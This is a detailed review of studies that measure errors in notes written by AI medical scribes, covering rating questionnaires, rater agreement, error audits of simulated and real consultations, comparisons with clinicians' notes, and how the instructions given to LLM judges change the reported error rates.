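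Graders may also disagree about whether there is an error at all. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* (Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), seven trainee doctors rated AI summaries of 31 calls about suspected heart attacks. In one call, a doctor mentioned that the patient had cirrhosis and an altered mental state, and the summary gave a diagnosis of hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver failure. Raters marked inferences like this as hallucinations because nobody had stated them, but they were often clinically accurate, and a rater who accepted them would have counted no error.

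### Rating the whole note

Many evaluations ask clinicians to rate the note as a whole instead of counting its errors. The usual questionnaire is the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, whose nine-item version (PDQI-9) dates from 2012. The *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) recommends it for human feedback on AI-written discharge summaries. Raters give a note 1 to 5 points each for being up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, synthesised and internally consistent, for a total of 9 to 45. "Synthesised" means that the note reflects the author's understanding of the patient and ability to plan their care.

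None of the items asks specifically about invented content, so researchers studying AI notes have added their own. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* uses ten items, as do Draper and colleagues. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, a study from the scribe company Suki, use eleven. The results are difficult to compare:

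| Study | Changes to the PDQI-9 | Score for AI text |
|---|---|---|
| *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* | Drops "up to date"; adds freedom from hallucination and from bias | Mean 36.2 out of 50 |
| Draper and colleagues | Ten-item version adapted for scribes | Median of at least 45.5 out of 50 for five of seven products |
| Palm and colleagues | Drops "up to date"; adds suitability for the specialty, fairness and a yes/no question on hallucination | Mean 4.20 out of 5 |
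| Wrenn and colleagues | Drops "up to date" and "synthesised"; adds freedom from hallucination | Mean 4.6 out of 5 |

Raters often disagree about the same note. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study of 220 emergency-department notes, some written by human scribes, in which the correlation between two raters' scores was 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement on which notes were better and 0 would be none. One rater gave a note 18 out of 45, and the other gave it 41. Yet each rater's answers to the nine questions tended to rise and fall together, which suggests that many raters formed one overall impression and marked every item to match.

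The questionnaire's developers had found much better agreement in 2012, with an intraclass correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect. The raters in the 2017 study had no training in the questionnaire, saw only one consultation and spent two to four minutes on each note. They also included nurses, who may need different things from a note than doctors do. Training might therefore help, but the 2017 result is a reason to distrust any PDQI-9 score from untrained raters.

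The percentage of identical scores can overstate how reliable raters are, because some scores match by chance. Wrenn and colleagues' raters gave identical scores 62% of the time, but two people who each gave a 5 to a random 80% of items and a 4 to the rest would match 68% of the time. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 0 when agreement is no better than chance, averaged only 0.19 for Wrenn and colleagues' raters.

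Palm and colleagues reported mostly high agreement, using a different statistic called rWG. It compares the spread of the raters' scores with the spread expected if they had chosen from 1 to 5 at random. If, for every note, one of two raters gave a 4 and the other a 5, they would get at least 0.75, above the study's threshold for high agreement, even if they never agreed on which of two notes was better. One of the cardiology raters gave consistently lower scores than everyone else, and the researchers called this rater a "hard grader".

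Newer instruments may not solve this. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) introduced the PDSQI-9 for AI summaries of several documents, because older questionnaires were often unsuitable for AI-written text. Suki is developing a rival tool, and its researchers conclude in Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows, researchers at Suki challenge the industry's quality playbook* that newer tools, including the PDSQI-9 and Asgari and colleagues' method, still have low reliability.

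### What scores and counts each miss

Palm and colleagues' results show that an average score can hide invented content. They compared Suki's notes on 97 real consultations with notes that physicians wrote from the same recordings. The overall scores were almost identical, 4.20 for the AI and 4.25 for the physicians, but raters found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. The AI notes scored lower on accuracy but higher on thoroughness. Raters preferred the AI's note overall 47% of the time and the physician's 39%.

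A rater who has not heard the consultation is even less able to judge accuracy. One rater in the 2017 study said it was impossible without having been there, and gave every note a 4 for accuracy. Such a rater could give a fluent note with a false "no known allergies" full marks on most of the other items. Draper and colleagues' rater had the recordings and transcripts, but the total quality scores still correlated only weakly with the severity-weighted error scores, though the accuracy item alone correlated more strongly.

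Error counts miss faults such as repetition and poor organisation. One scribe in Draper and colleagues' study wrote a repetitive 534-word note about a skin rash. Another note concerned a patient whose rash was a suspected side effect of apixaban, a blood thinner prescribed for an irregular heartbeat. It scored 1 out of 5 for organisation because it covered the rash and the heart treatment in separate places, so a reader had to work out the connection. Such a note could have perfect recall and precision and still lead a busy doctor to renew the drug without thinking about the rash.

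Draper and colleagues recommend using the questionnaire to compare products and the severity-weighted count for safety reviews. But they caution that nobody has established what score on either would make a note acceptable for clinical use.

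## What human reviewers found in notes from medical scribes

Most audits of AI scribes use simulated visits so that researchers have a script or recording to check the draft against. Real visits are harder to audit because the recording may be gone, and often only the doctor who will sign the note knows what happened.

### Simulated visits

Biro and colleagues used scripts that a senior physician had edited from recordings of 11 real outpatient visits, in specialties from paediatrics to cancer care. A researcher read the patient's part and a medical resident (a doctor in specialist training) read the physician's part, with one of two commercial scribes running. Two residents read each script for each product, which produced 44 draft notes. The residents then looked for errors in the drafts, and two researchers sorted them into the four classes from Hose's scheme.

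They found 127 errors in 31 of the 44 drafts (70%). The two products made nearly the same number of errors, but of different kinds:

| Class of error | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 55 (83%) | 33 (54%) |
| Addition | 3 | 7 |
| Wrong output | 4 | 6 |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | 4 | 15 |
| Total | 66 | 61 |

A buyer could not tell from the products' similar totals that their drafts need different corrections. A doctor using Product A mainly has to remember what is missing, such as which ear she examined, while a doctor using Product B also has to delete a good deal of clutter. Biro and colleagues do not say whether the residents had the script when they reviewed the drafts. If the residents worked from memory, they probably missed some omissions.

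Anderson and colleagues instead checked notes from five AI scribe platforms against lists of key facts. They used recordings of 14 visits that actors had performed for an earlier project on human scribes, for which two clinical experts had listed the key facts. Between December 2024 and February 2025, they played the recordings to the platforms through a phone in a quiet room. On average, the notes omitted or misreported 26.3% of the key facts, and 76.3% of the errors were omissions.

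The only free platform raised that average considerably, because it got 46.1% of the facts wrong or left them out. The four commercial platforms ranged from 16.7% to 23.3% and averaged 21.3%. These percentages are safer to quote than the paper's average of 16.4 errors per visit, because the confidence interval printed beside that figure runs from 9 to 11, which excludes it.

Two clinicians on the research team graded how much harm each error could do. They judged that about three errors per visit could cause moderate to severe harm, with averages of 1.4 to 3.0 on the commercial platforms and 6.2 on the free one. Of the 13 errors they considered most dangerous, nine were omissions and five involved medicines. Two platforms left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy. Another omitted one of a patient's Parkinson's drugs and replaced the name of a second with the name of an anticonvulsant.

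The reviewers thought only one error could have been fatal. The doctor had said that a patient with pneumonia and sepsis needed immediate admission and a specific dose of an intravenous antibiotic. In the free platform's note, admission was to be considered and antibiotics were to start only if tests confirmed an infection.

ChatGPT had made a similar mistake in an earlier test on the same set of visits. Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024), in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, gave it professional transcripts of the 14 visits and a one-line instruction to write a SOAP note. In the pneumonia case, one of its notes put off the decision to admit the patient. Something in that conversation may cause language models to make this mistake, but the free platform could also have been running on a similar model.

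ChatGPT averaged 23.6 errors per visit, and 86.3% of them were omissions. Those figures are now mainly of historical interest, since they come from an old model with almost no instructions. But Kernberg and colleagues also ran every transcript three times, which later auditors did not do. ChatGPT reported only 53% of the facts correctly in all three notes, and nearly 30% correctly in just one or two.

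In Anderson's study, all five platforms correctly recorded the same 35.8% of the facts and all five failed on another 4.3%. Some platforms got the remaining 60% or so right and others didn't. Some of this variation could come from differences between runs, which Kernberg found even within a single model, rather than from differences between products, because each platform processed each visit only once.

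Draper and colleagues tested seven commercial scribes on eight GP consultations between August 2024 and January 2025. Actors performed the consultations, which lasted about seven minutes on average, and the researchers compared every note with a human-checked transcript. Most errors were omissions, with a median of one per consultation for the best products and six for the worst. Inventions and statements that contradicted the recording each made up about 8% of errors.

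The products' most common omissions were psychosocial details, normal findings and symptoms the patient had reported. The psychosocial details included stress at work and fears of cancer or dementia. A doctor might reasonably leave some of this information out of a short note, but a patient's fear of cancer is often the reason for the visit.

Some consultations were much harder to summarise than others. The median number of errors was zero for a consultation about headaches and five for one about a rash. In the headache consultation the clinician gave a clear diagnosis and plan, whereas the cause of the rash was uncertain and the patient needed more tests. A test of clear-cut cases would therefore make every product look more accurate than it is. In a consultation about prostate symptoms, four of the seven scribes added a diagnosis the clinician had not made, usually benign enlargement of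 the prostate. Because that diagnosis was plausible, a clinician could easily sign the note without noticing the error.

Draper and colleagues found no significant link between the length of a note and its number of errors. Each product seemed to produce notes of about the same length, whether the consultation lasted five minutes or eleven. This is further evidence that short notes alone don't explain the free platform's poor results in Anderson's audit.

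*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six scribes for primary care. Reviewers found omissions in the output of all six but still rated every product's notes good or excellent.

### Real visits, reviewed by the doctors who held them

In July and August 2024, 31 doctors at UC Davis Health in California volunteered to try an ambient scribe, which drafted 7,545 notes. For *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked each doctor to rate 20 drafts from their own visits. Most rated fewer, for a total of 356, or 4.7% of the drafts. For each type of problem, the doctor said whether the draft had it and graded the harm it could cause if left uncorrected, from 0 to 5.

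| Problem | Drafts affected | Drafts with a grade of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Invented detail | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Something from the visit included by mistake or attributed to the wrong person | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

The 23 serious problems came from 19 drafts, or 5.3% of the sample. If the sample was typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained an error that could have caused serious harm. One such error was an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the doctor's plan. Another was a statement that a patient had diabetes.

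The 5.3% would be higher if a grade of 3 counted as serious. One doctor gave a 3 to a draft that wrongly said the patient was on methadone, and doctors gave a 3 to another 35 problems. The 11.5% for invented details is also an undercount, because Taylor and colleagues treated a grade of 0 as no concern. In one draft, the scribe had added advice on substance abuse that the doctor never gave, and the doctor graded it 0.

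A doctor who reviews her own visit can catch errors that an outside auditor can't, because she knows what she saw and decided. If the GP in the knee consultation felt that the joint was warm but didn't say so, and the draft records no warmth, she will see that the draft is wrong. An auditor with the transcript could tell only that nobody mentioned warmth.

A doctor checking a draft note won't notice that it omits something she didn't take in during the visit. If she was reaching for the blood-pressure cuff when the patient mentioned taking amlodipine, a draft that leaves it out will look complete to her. Maxim Topaz, an AI researcher at Columbia University School of Nursing, told Federal Practitioner that scribes under-report patients' concerns that "drift past in conversation". Doctors are probably more likely to overlook those concerns too.

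Biro and colleagues point out that delay makes omissions harder to spot, because the doctor has to recall the missing detail after seeing several other patients. At UC Davis, the doctors began half of their ratings more than 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter more than 21 hours after.

The omission question asked whether the draft left out anything the doctor would have included if she had written or dictated the note without AI. So omissions included examination findings nobody spoke aloud, which no audio scribe could have recorded, but not patient remarks that she would have left out, even if another doctor would have written them down.

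The severity grades are consistent with doctors overlooking some omissions. In the simulated visits, where reviewers had a transcript or a checklist, omissions made up 60% of Draper's severe errors and nine of Anderson's 13 worst. In Taylor's audit, they made up only seven of 23. Self-review would produce this pattern if doctors tended to forget the same things the scribe left out, but the evidence is weak because the numbers are small and the grading scales differ.

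Editing records cannot replace an audit of the drafts. The scribe's vendor supplied editing data for 960 of the drafts. Doctors changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of these drafts untouched. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 drafts with data, about four times as much as the family doctors, yet they reported no problems in the 26 drafts they rated. They may have been rewriting for style or may have had a higher threshold for calling something an error.

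Self-review is common because it is quick. Taylor's doctors took a median of 38 seconds to enter each rating. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians at one medical group also checked random samples of their own notes, and the study describes omissions and inventions as infrequent. Without an independent check against recordings, it is hard to know how many errors the clinicians missed because they had forgotten what was said.

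### AI notes against human notes

Doctors' own notes are faulty too, and a hospital deciding whether to buy a scribe needs to know how the scribe's notes compare with them. *An intelligent listening framework for capturing encounter notes from a doctor-patient dialog* describes a 1975 study that compared recordings of 51 visits to a children's clinic with the doctors' records. The records omitted 12% of the allergies, 31% of the reasons for follow-up and 51% of the causes of illness mentioned in the recordings. Omissions are also common in intensive care, according to *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*.

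The four commercial platforms in Anderson's audit omitted 13% to 19% of the key facts, so AI scribes may omit no more than doctors did in 1975. The two studies are hard to compare, though, because they were half a century apart and used different visits and different lists of facts. It would be fairer to compare notes written by people and software for the same visits.

Reddy and colleagues' study of 11 AI scribes did this, with funding from the Veterans Health Administration, the US health service for former soldiers. Three clinicians wrote notes on each of the five simulated visits, and six raters scored every note. Awesome Capital's *Physicians Beat AI Scribes on Clinical Note Quality, Study Shows* (2026), a reposted news report, gives the average scores for all five:

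| Visit | Difficulty in the recording | Human notes | AI notes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back pain | Background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
| Chest pain | Doctor and patient wore masks | 42.2 | 34.8 | 7.4 |
| Heart failure, with a nurse care manager | None reported | 38.4 | 32.8 | 5.6 |
| Pharmacy consultation | Patient had an accent | 39.6 | 36.3 | 3.3 |
| New patient | Clinician and patient had accents | 41.8 | 38.7 | 3.1 |

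The noisy visit raises the average gap from 4.9 points to 8.6. Noise can't explain the whole gap, because the human notes also scored significantly higher on the heart-failure visit, which had no reported sound problem. The two visits with accents had the smallest gaps, and neither gap was statistically significant. With only three human notes for each visit, that is not strong evidence that the AI notes were as good as the human ones.

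The AI notes scored lower than the human notes, with the largest gap in thoroughness (about 1.2 points out of 5), followed by organisation and usefulness. They also scored 0.9 points lower on freedom from hallucination. Reddy's contracts with the vendors prevented the team from reporting results for individual products, so a hospital can't tell whether any of the 11 products matched the clinicians.

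The people in this study had an easier job than a working doctor because they had no patient in front of them. Federal Practitioner reports that the researchers acknowledged this and said they had not tested professional scribes, who might have done even better. In an editorial published with the study, Aaron Tierney and Kristine Lee of the Permanente Medical Group called for tests of real-world performance. They also argued that note quality has to be balanced against AI scribes' apparent benefits for burnout and paperwork.

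Palm and colleagues used real visits, and the results were much closer. The recordings came from Suki's customers in October 2024. The company's staff excluded any that could identify the patient, were in other languages or were too poor to transcribe. Only 126 of the 930 visits they screened qualified, and 97 went into the study. These were probably easier to summarise than ordinary consultations.

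The physicians who wrote the human notes had not been at the visits. The two clinicians who rated each pair of notes did not know which one was Suki's. Suki's notes were less concise, scoring 3.72 out of 5 for succinctness against the physicians' 4.40.

Raters found invented details in 20% of the physicians' notes, which supports the objection that people also make things up, or at least write things that a reviewer can't find in the recording. Fox and colleagues suspect that the figure is also partly due to the raters applying a strict standard. Under the same standard, the AI notes did significantly worse, with invented details in 31%. The study was done by the company that sells the AI product.

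The study is also limited because one doctor wrote all the human notes in each specialty. The two raters in obstetrics and gynaecology preferred the human note in 88% and 65% of cases, while the two in cardiology preferred it in only 15% and 35%. Suki may have been better at cardiology, or the cardiologist may have written worse notes than the gynaecologist.

Two other comparisons used notes that people had written at work. In the Australian trial, Memon and colleagues compared 18 clinicians' notes with AI notes from the same appointments. The AI notes scored 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' 34.6. The AI did better on thoroughness and organisation, and slightly worse on accuracy. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, describes a comparison of the AI scribe Abridge with human scribes across 710 emergency visits. The notes were of similar quality for adults, but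 the AI's were worse for children. Doctors also typed more of the note themselves when they used the AI.

When clinicians could write from a recording without interruption, their notes beat the AI drafts clearly in Reddy's study and narrowly in Palm's. The AI drafts did about as well as notes from a working clinic, although 18 pairs is a very small sample. The objection therefore has some force, because a hospital that measures scribes against a perfect note applies a standard that its doctors don't meet either.

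These findings don't settle whether scribes make records safer, because a doctor's omission and a scribe's omission have different consequences. A GP who leaves the sister's knee replacement out of her own note has usually heard it and decided it doesn't matter, but when a scribe leaves it out, nobody has made that decision unless the GP notices. None of these studies compared scribe drafts that a doctor had corrected with notes that a doctor had written alone, which are the records patients end up with. Taylor Anderson, who led the five-platform audit, told Federal Practitioner that she knew of no research on the edited notes that go into the chart.

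### The audits side by side

| Study | Consultations | Reviewers | Unit | Main result | Who ran or funded it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernberg and colleagues | 14 acted visits, 42 notes | Two raters with a checklist | Errors | 23.6 per visit; 86.3% omissions | Oregon Health & Science University |
| Biro and colleagues | 11 scripts from real visits, 44 notes | Residents who had read the doctor's part | Errors | 2.9 per note; 83% and 54% omissions | MedStar Health; no conflicts declared |
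| Anderson and colleagues | 14 acted visits, 70 notes | Researchers with a checklist | Key facts | 26.3% wrong or missing; 76.3% of errors omissions | Oregon Health & Science University and MedStar Health; no conflicts declared |
| Draper and colleagues | 8 acted consultations, 56 notes | Researchers with a transcript; four doctors graded severity | Errors | 83.8% omissions | University of the West of England and NHS England |
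| Taylor and colleagues | 356 real visits | The doctor who held the visit | Notes with each problem | Omissions in 18.0%, inventions in 11.5% | UC Davis Health, which was piloting the scribe |
| Reddy and colleagues | 5 acted visits | 30 blinded raters | Score out of 50 | AI 3.1 to 23.5 points below people | Veterans Health Administration |
| Palm and colleagues | 97 real recorded visits | Two blinded clinicians per note | Notes with an invention | 31% of AI notes, 20% of human notes | Suki, which sells the scribe |

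Omissions were the most common problem in all five audits that counted them separately, whether the reviewer was a resident, a researcher with a checklist or the patient's own doctor. Draper found that inventions were rarer but more likely to be serious. Taylor's audit fits that finding, as doctors graded 22% of the inventions 4 or 5, compared with 11% of the omissions. Medicines come up repeatedly among the worst errors of both kinds.

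The rates are probably out of date. All of these studies used software from February 2025 or earlier, except possibly Reddy's, whose test dates are unclear. Palm and colleagues described their own results as already somewhat outdated when they published them. Newer models may well make fewer errors of every kind, but omissions will probably remain the largest group in audits like these, because reviewers will always disagree with some choices about what to leave out.

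The audits differ much more on how many errors a note contains. Biro's residents found about three per note, while reviewers using Anderson's checklist found about 16, even though both teams tested commercial scribes on outpatient visits at around the same time. Joshua Biro also co-wrote both papers.

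## How the reviewing standard changes the count

Part of the gap between Biro's count and Anderson's probably comes from what each team considered an error. We don't know how large that part is because neither team measured the effect of its reviewing standard, the instructions for what to count. Fox and colleagues did measure theirs. In August 2026 they published a census of errors by three commercial scribes, then reviewed a sample of the same suspected errors again under different instructions.

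### Three scribes, 142 consultations

The team ran the same 142 consultations, none with a real patient, through three products it calls Scribes A, B and C. Fifty-seven were mock British GP consultations between real clinicians and actors, and 45 were simulated American outpatient visits. The team wrote the other 40, and in 30 of them it planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribes B and C received audio. Scribe A received the transcript and produced two notes per consultation in different formats, which brought the total to 565 notes. The notes date from June and August 2026, so the software was more than a year newer than in most earlier audits.

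Language models did most of the auditing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went through every note twelve times, looking for one kind of error in each of the first eleven passes and for any other errors in the twelfth. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them as medium or high importance. The team dropped the rest without checking them.

Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then each reviewed the 5,898 candidates against the full note and transcript, with instructions to refute any candidate they could defend refuting. Both accepted 423 candidates and both rejected 4,663. They disagreed on the other 812, and a third model, GPT-5.4, accepted 195 of those. That left 618 verified findings, about one candidate in ten. Claude was partly checking its own work, but it rejected more candidates than GPT-5.5 did.

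At least one verified failure appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). This rate depends on the mix of consultations. It was 43.4% for the mock British consultations and 18.3% for those with planted details, so the planted details did not inflate the overall rate.

The rates by product were 21.3% for Scribe A, 40.4% for Scribe B and 42.3% for Scribe C. Fox and colleagues warn against reading these as a ranking, partly because Scribe A did not have to process audio.

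None of the products had access to a patient's file, which would normally supply a name and sex. Removing every finding about an invented identity lowers the overall rate to 27.3%, and also removing invented dates lowers it to 24.8%. Removing both makes Scribe B's rate slightly higher than Scribe C's. The 24.8% is not an estimate for a scribe connected to patients' files, because a file could also prevent other errors or introduce out-of-date information.

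### The error catalogue

Software sorted most of the findings into 17 groups by their descriptions. Several passes could find the same mistake, so the team also estimated the number of distinct errors. These are the five largest groups and two smaller ones:

| Error | Findings | Distinct errors (estimate) | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies or medicines wrong or missing | 111 | 47 | 33 | Half the prescribed dose of paracetamol |
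| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | 34 | A patient named "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand |
| Working diagnosis missing | 53 | 32 | 22 | No mention of the gastroenteritis the doctor suspected |
| Vague time turned into a date | 44 | 20 | 17 | "Yesterday" became August 9, 2026 |
| Patient's account written up as an examination | 42 | 13 | 10 | A rash described as if the doctor had seen it |
| Planned test written up as done | 32 | Not reported | 11 | A heart tracing that reception had yet to arrange |
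| Withdrawn treatment written up as given | 11 | 2 | 1 | A thumb splint |

Some of the medicine errors were substitutions. Scribe C replaced the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug nobody had mentioned. It also changed Cetraben, a moisturiser, to cetirizine, an antihistamine, which looks like a speech-recognition error. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but Scribe B recorded a definite aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

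The invented examinations came from Scribes B and C. In one telephone consultation, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. Scribe C's note still included a physical-examination section describing the rash. Fox and colleagues can't say how often this happens, because they don't know how many of the 142 consultations were by telephone. Another note listed a temperature the patient had taken at home among the clinic's measurements, and gave it as 13.7°C instead of 37°C.

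All three scribes recorded planned tests as done. In a related error, a discussion of two possible antibiotics became two prescriptions. The team probably undercounted errors like these, because the reviewing models accepted only 4.5% of the candidate errors in which a plan or possibility was recorded as fact.

The splint case fits none of the published error classes well. A clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb still, then said "sorry yeah not a thumb spica" and chose a wrist brace. Two products recorded the thumb spica as applied. They treated a cancelled decision as final, which differs from inventing a splint the clinician never mentioned. The census includes only one such consultation, so it can show that this error occurs but not how often.

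All the notes that left out the working diagnosis came from Scribe A. The omission occurred in both of the product's note formats, which suggests a design fault the vendor could fix. Most other kinds of error occurred in more than one product.

A language model graded 476 of 617 findings as critical, meaning they could plausibly change the patient's care or safety. The team had already filtered out most of the less important errors, so this share doesn't apply to scribe errors in general.

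### The same suspected errors under a different instruction

For the experiment, Fox and colleagues drew 115 of the 565 notes. These 115 had 1,295 candidate errors, which Claude Opus 5 reviewed again. The evidence and settings stayed the same, and only the instruction changed.

The original instruction was to reject a candidate whenever the model was uncertain. It also listed grounds for rejection, including paraphrase, normal documentation conventions, justified clinical inference and lack of clinical importance. The new instruction was to accept a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected before it entered the record, even if the problem was minor or arguable.

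Fox and colleagues call the original instruction strict and the new one lenient. The names are confusing because they describe how much proof of an error the model requires. A strict reviewer requires more proof, so it passes more notes.

| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates accepted | Notes with at least one accepted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
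| Both, with GPT-5.4 settling disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The 9.3% and 79.0% are shares of suspected errors, not error rates for the scribes. The last column is closer to what a vendor might advertise, and it ranges from 28% to 97% for the same notes. The lenient review accepted all 134 candidates that the three-model panel had accepted, plus another 889.

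The lenient instruction required less proof and also let trivial errors count, so the 97% doesn't mean that nearly every note was dangerous. The effect is clearest for text under the wrong heading, where acceptance rose from 4.3% to 88.5%. Such text is often worth moving, but a reviewer who has to reject immaterial faults can nearly always find a reason to reject this one. Without an experiment that relaxed the burden of proof but still excluded trivial errors, it is unclear how much of the rise from 28% to 97% should worry a doctor.

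The choice of model also mattered. With the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found at least one error in 55% of notes, and Claude in 28%. Two honest auditors could therefore publish identical instructions and report very different error rates for the same product. Using several models didn't settle which rate was right. The three-model panel accepted only one percentage point more candidates than Claude alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

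The reviewing standard also changed how the products compared. The strict panel accepted a share of candidates 4.5 times as high for the worst product as for the best. Under the lenient instruction, the ratio was only 1.2, and Scribes B and C swapped ranks. Scribe A had the lowest share under both standards.

The team ran each review only once. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so some of the smaller differences might change in a second run. A jump from 9.3% to 79.0% is very unlikely to result from this variation alone.

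### Why so few of the findings were omissions

Omissions made up only 23.1% of the census's findings, compared with 54% to 86% of errors in the audits by Biro and colleagues, Anderson, and Kernberg. The lower share doesn't mean that the newer scribes left less out. The pass for omissions produced 1,284 candidates, more than any other targeted pass, but the panel accepted only 6.1% of them, while it accepted 24.6% of the candidate fabrications.

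Whether something counts as an omission depends on a judgement about what belongs in the note, so a reviewer told to reject doubtful cases will reject many suspected omissions.

To find out why the panel had rejected so many, the team asked GPT-5.5 to classify 40 of the rejected omissions:

| Reason for rejection | Candidates |
|---|---|
| The fact was not important enough | 17 |
| The fact appeared elsewhere in the note | 10 |
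| This kind of note did not need the fact | 9 |
| No good reason: a real omission | 3 |
| The fact was never in the transcript | 1 |

Other auditors would have counted as omissions some of the ten facts that appeared elsewhere. If the draft for the knee consultation left the swollen ankles out of the patient's history but said under Plan, "amlodipine reduced because of ankle swelling", the panel would treat the swelling as recorded. Fox and colleagues cite published methods that check each section separately, and under those methods the swelling would count as missing from the history.

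The panel's strictness explains only part of the low share of omissions. If the panel had accepted candidates from the omission pass as readily as fabrications, omissions would still have made up only about 44% of the findings. In the 115 resampled notes, omissions were 31.1% of the candidates, so a reviewer who accepted every candidate would have reported that same share.

The search method probably explains the rest. Only one of the eleven targeted passes looked for omissions, and the team did not merge duplicates, so an invented allergy could count several times if several passes found it. Anderson's checklist, by contrast, made gaps easy to find. The model that ran the search may also have missed omissions. The team's companion study, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), finds that language models are much better at checking what a note contains than at detecting what it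 lacks.

Counting notes instead of errors removes the effect of duplicates. Counted this way, the panel's 15.4% is close to the 18.0% from Taylor's doctors.

### What the clinicians confirmed

Two clinicians checked samples of the panel's decisions without knowing what the panel had decided. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 verified findings. Hannah Warren-Miell, a doctor who had no other part in the study, upheld all 12 in a separate sample. These results suggest that few of the 618 findings are false, although the samples are small.

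The researchers had mixed 13 rejected candidates into the samples, and the clinicians judged all 13 genuine too. In one, a patient's clinician had speculated about the patient's medicines and the patient had given an ambiguous "yes", which the scribe recorded as a confirmed list of current medication.

The panel may have rejected many real errors, or clinicians may tend to agree when shown a suspected error, since these two accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw. The samples included no deliberately false error claims, so we can't distinguish between these explanations.

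The 13 candidates came from 1,697 that the panel had rated highly important but rejected. If even half of those 1,697 were genuine, the panel would have rejected more real findings than it kept. Its rejections of less important candidates may be sounder. In a separate exercise, the physician on the team reviewed ten rejected omissions, judged eight of the rejections fair and abstained on the other two. However, most of those items included only part of the note.

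Clinicians who have to find errors for themselves report far fewer. Fox and colleagues describe a preprint by Bergman, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Quality, consistency, and clinical safety of AI-generated versus clinician-written clinical notes*, which covers 385 simulated consultations in five countries. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians working unaided found them in 6.2%. All the researchers worked for the vendor whose product they tested.

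The clinicians may have missed most of the errors, or the software may have flagged things that a clinician wouldn't call errors. Asking more clinicians probably wouldn't settle this easily. In another 2026 preprint from Bergman's team, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.24.

Fox and colleagues also have a commercial interest. They work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, and their advice that buyers should look closely at how vendors measure errors suits that business. They used none of Composo's products in the measurements and published their instructions, verdicts and code. However, they withheld the scribes' notes and product names, so outsiders can rerun the method but cannot check the findings against the original notes.

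### Whether a reasonable inference is an error

Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, argue that many reported hallucinations are sound medical reasoning. They work for Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software. Their test used SOAP notes that a language model had written from 100 medical conversations. An LLM judge (a language model that compares a record with the transcript) flagged errors in the notes.

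A literal version of the judge counted every claim as a hallucination unless someone had directly stated it, and produced an average hallucination rate of 35.2%. A permissive version accepted paraphrases, medical synonyms and any inference that a trained clinician would reasonably draw. Its rate was 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found.

Some of that drop has little to do with inference. The literal judge flagged "emesis" because the speakers had said "vomiting", and lisinopril because the patient had used its brand name, Zestril. Few people would call either a hallucination. The permissive judge also had a database of medical terms and drug names, and it could look for support in facts from every section of the note. The researchers did not test these changes separately. The judge and the annotators had similar averages, but they may have flagged different claims.

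The main disagreement is about cases like that of the paper's sample patient, a man with burning stomach pain who has taken ibuprofen nearly every day for six months. The doctor never names a diagnosis, but stops the ibuprofen, starts a drug to protect the stomach lining and orders a test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that can cause ulcers. The AI writes "Peptic ulcer disease" in its note.

Vachhani and colleagues defend this as a reasonable working diagnosis. A note that lists the treatment but not the reason for it is less useful to the next doctor. If developers penalise every such inference, their software may copy the conversation faithfully but leave out its medical meaning. Human note-writers draw inferences too, which may explain some of the "hallucinations" in the physicians' notes in Palm's study.

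The argument against accepting the diagnosis is that a later reader will take it as the doctor's own. This doctor may have deliberately held back until the test results arrived. The diagnosis isn't labelled "suspected" in the note, although the paper's example of an acceptable inference is "Likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease). A busy doctor could also miss the addition, as with the added prostate diagnosis in Draper's test.

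The permissive judge accepted some claims that are harder to defend. One was "Alert, in no acute distress", an observation of the patient that neither speaker made. The researchers justify it by the patient's normal vital signs, but the printed transcript contains none. A judge this permissive could approve some of the invented examinations in Fox's telephone consultations. It also accepted a suggestion to consider referring the man to a specialist, because guidelines recommend it. The doctor might well agree, but the note presents the suggestion as part of her plan.

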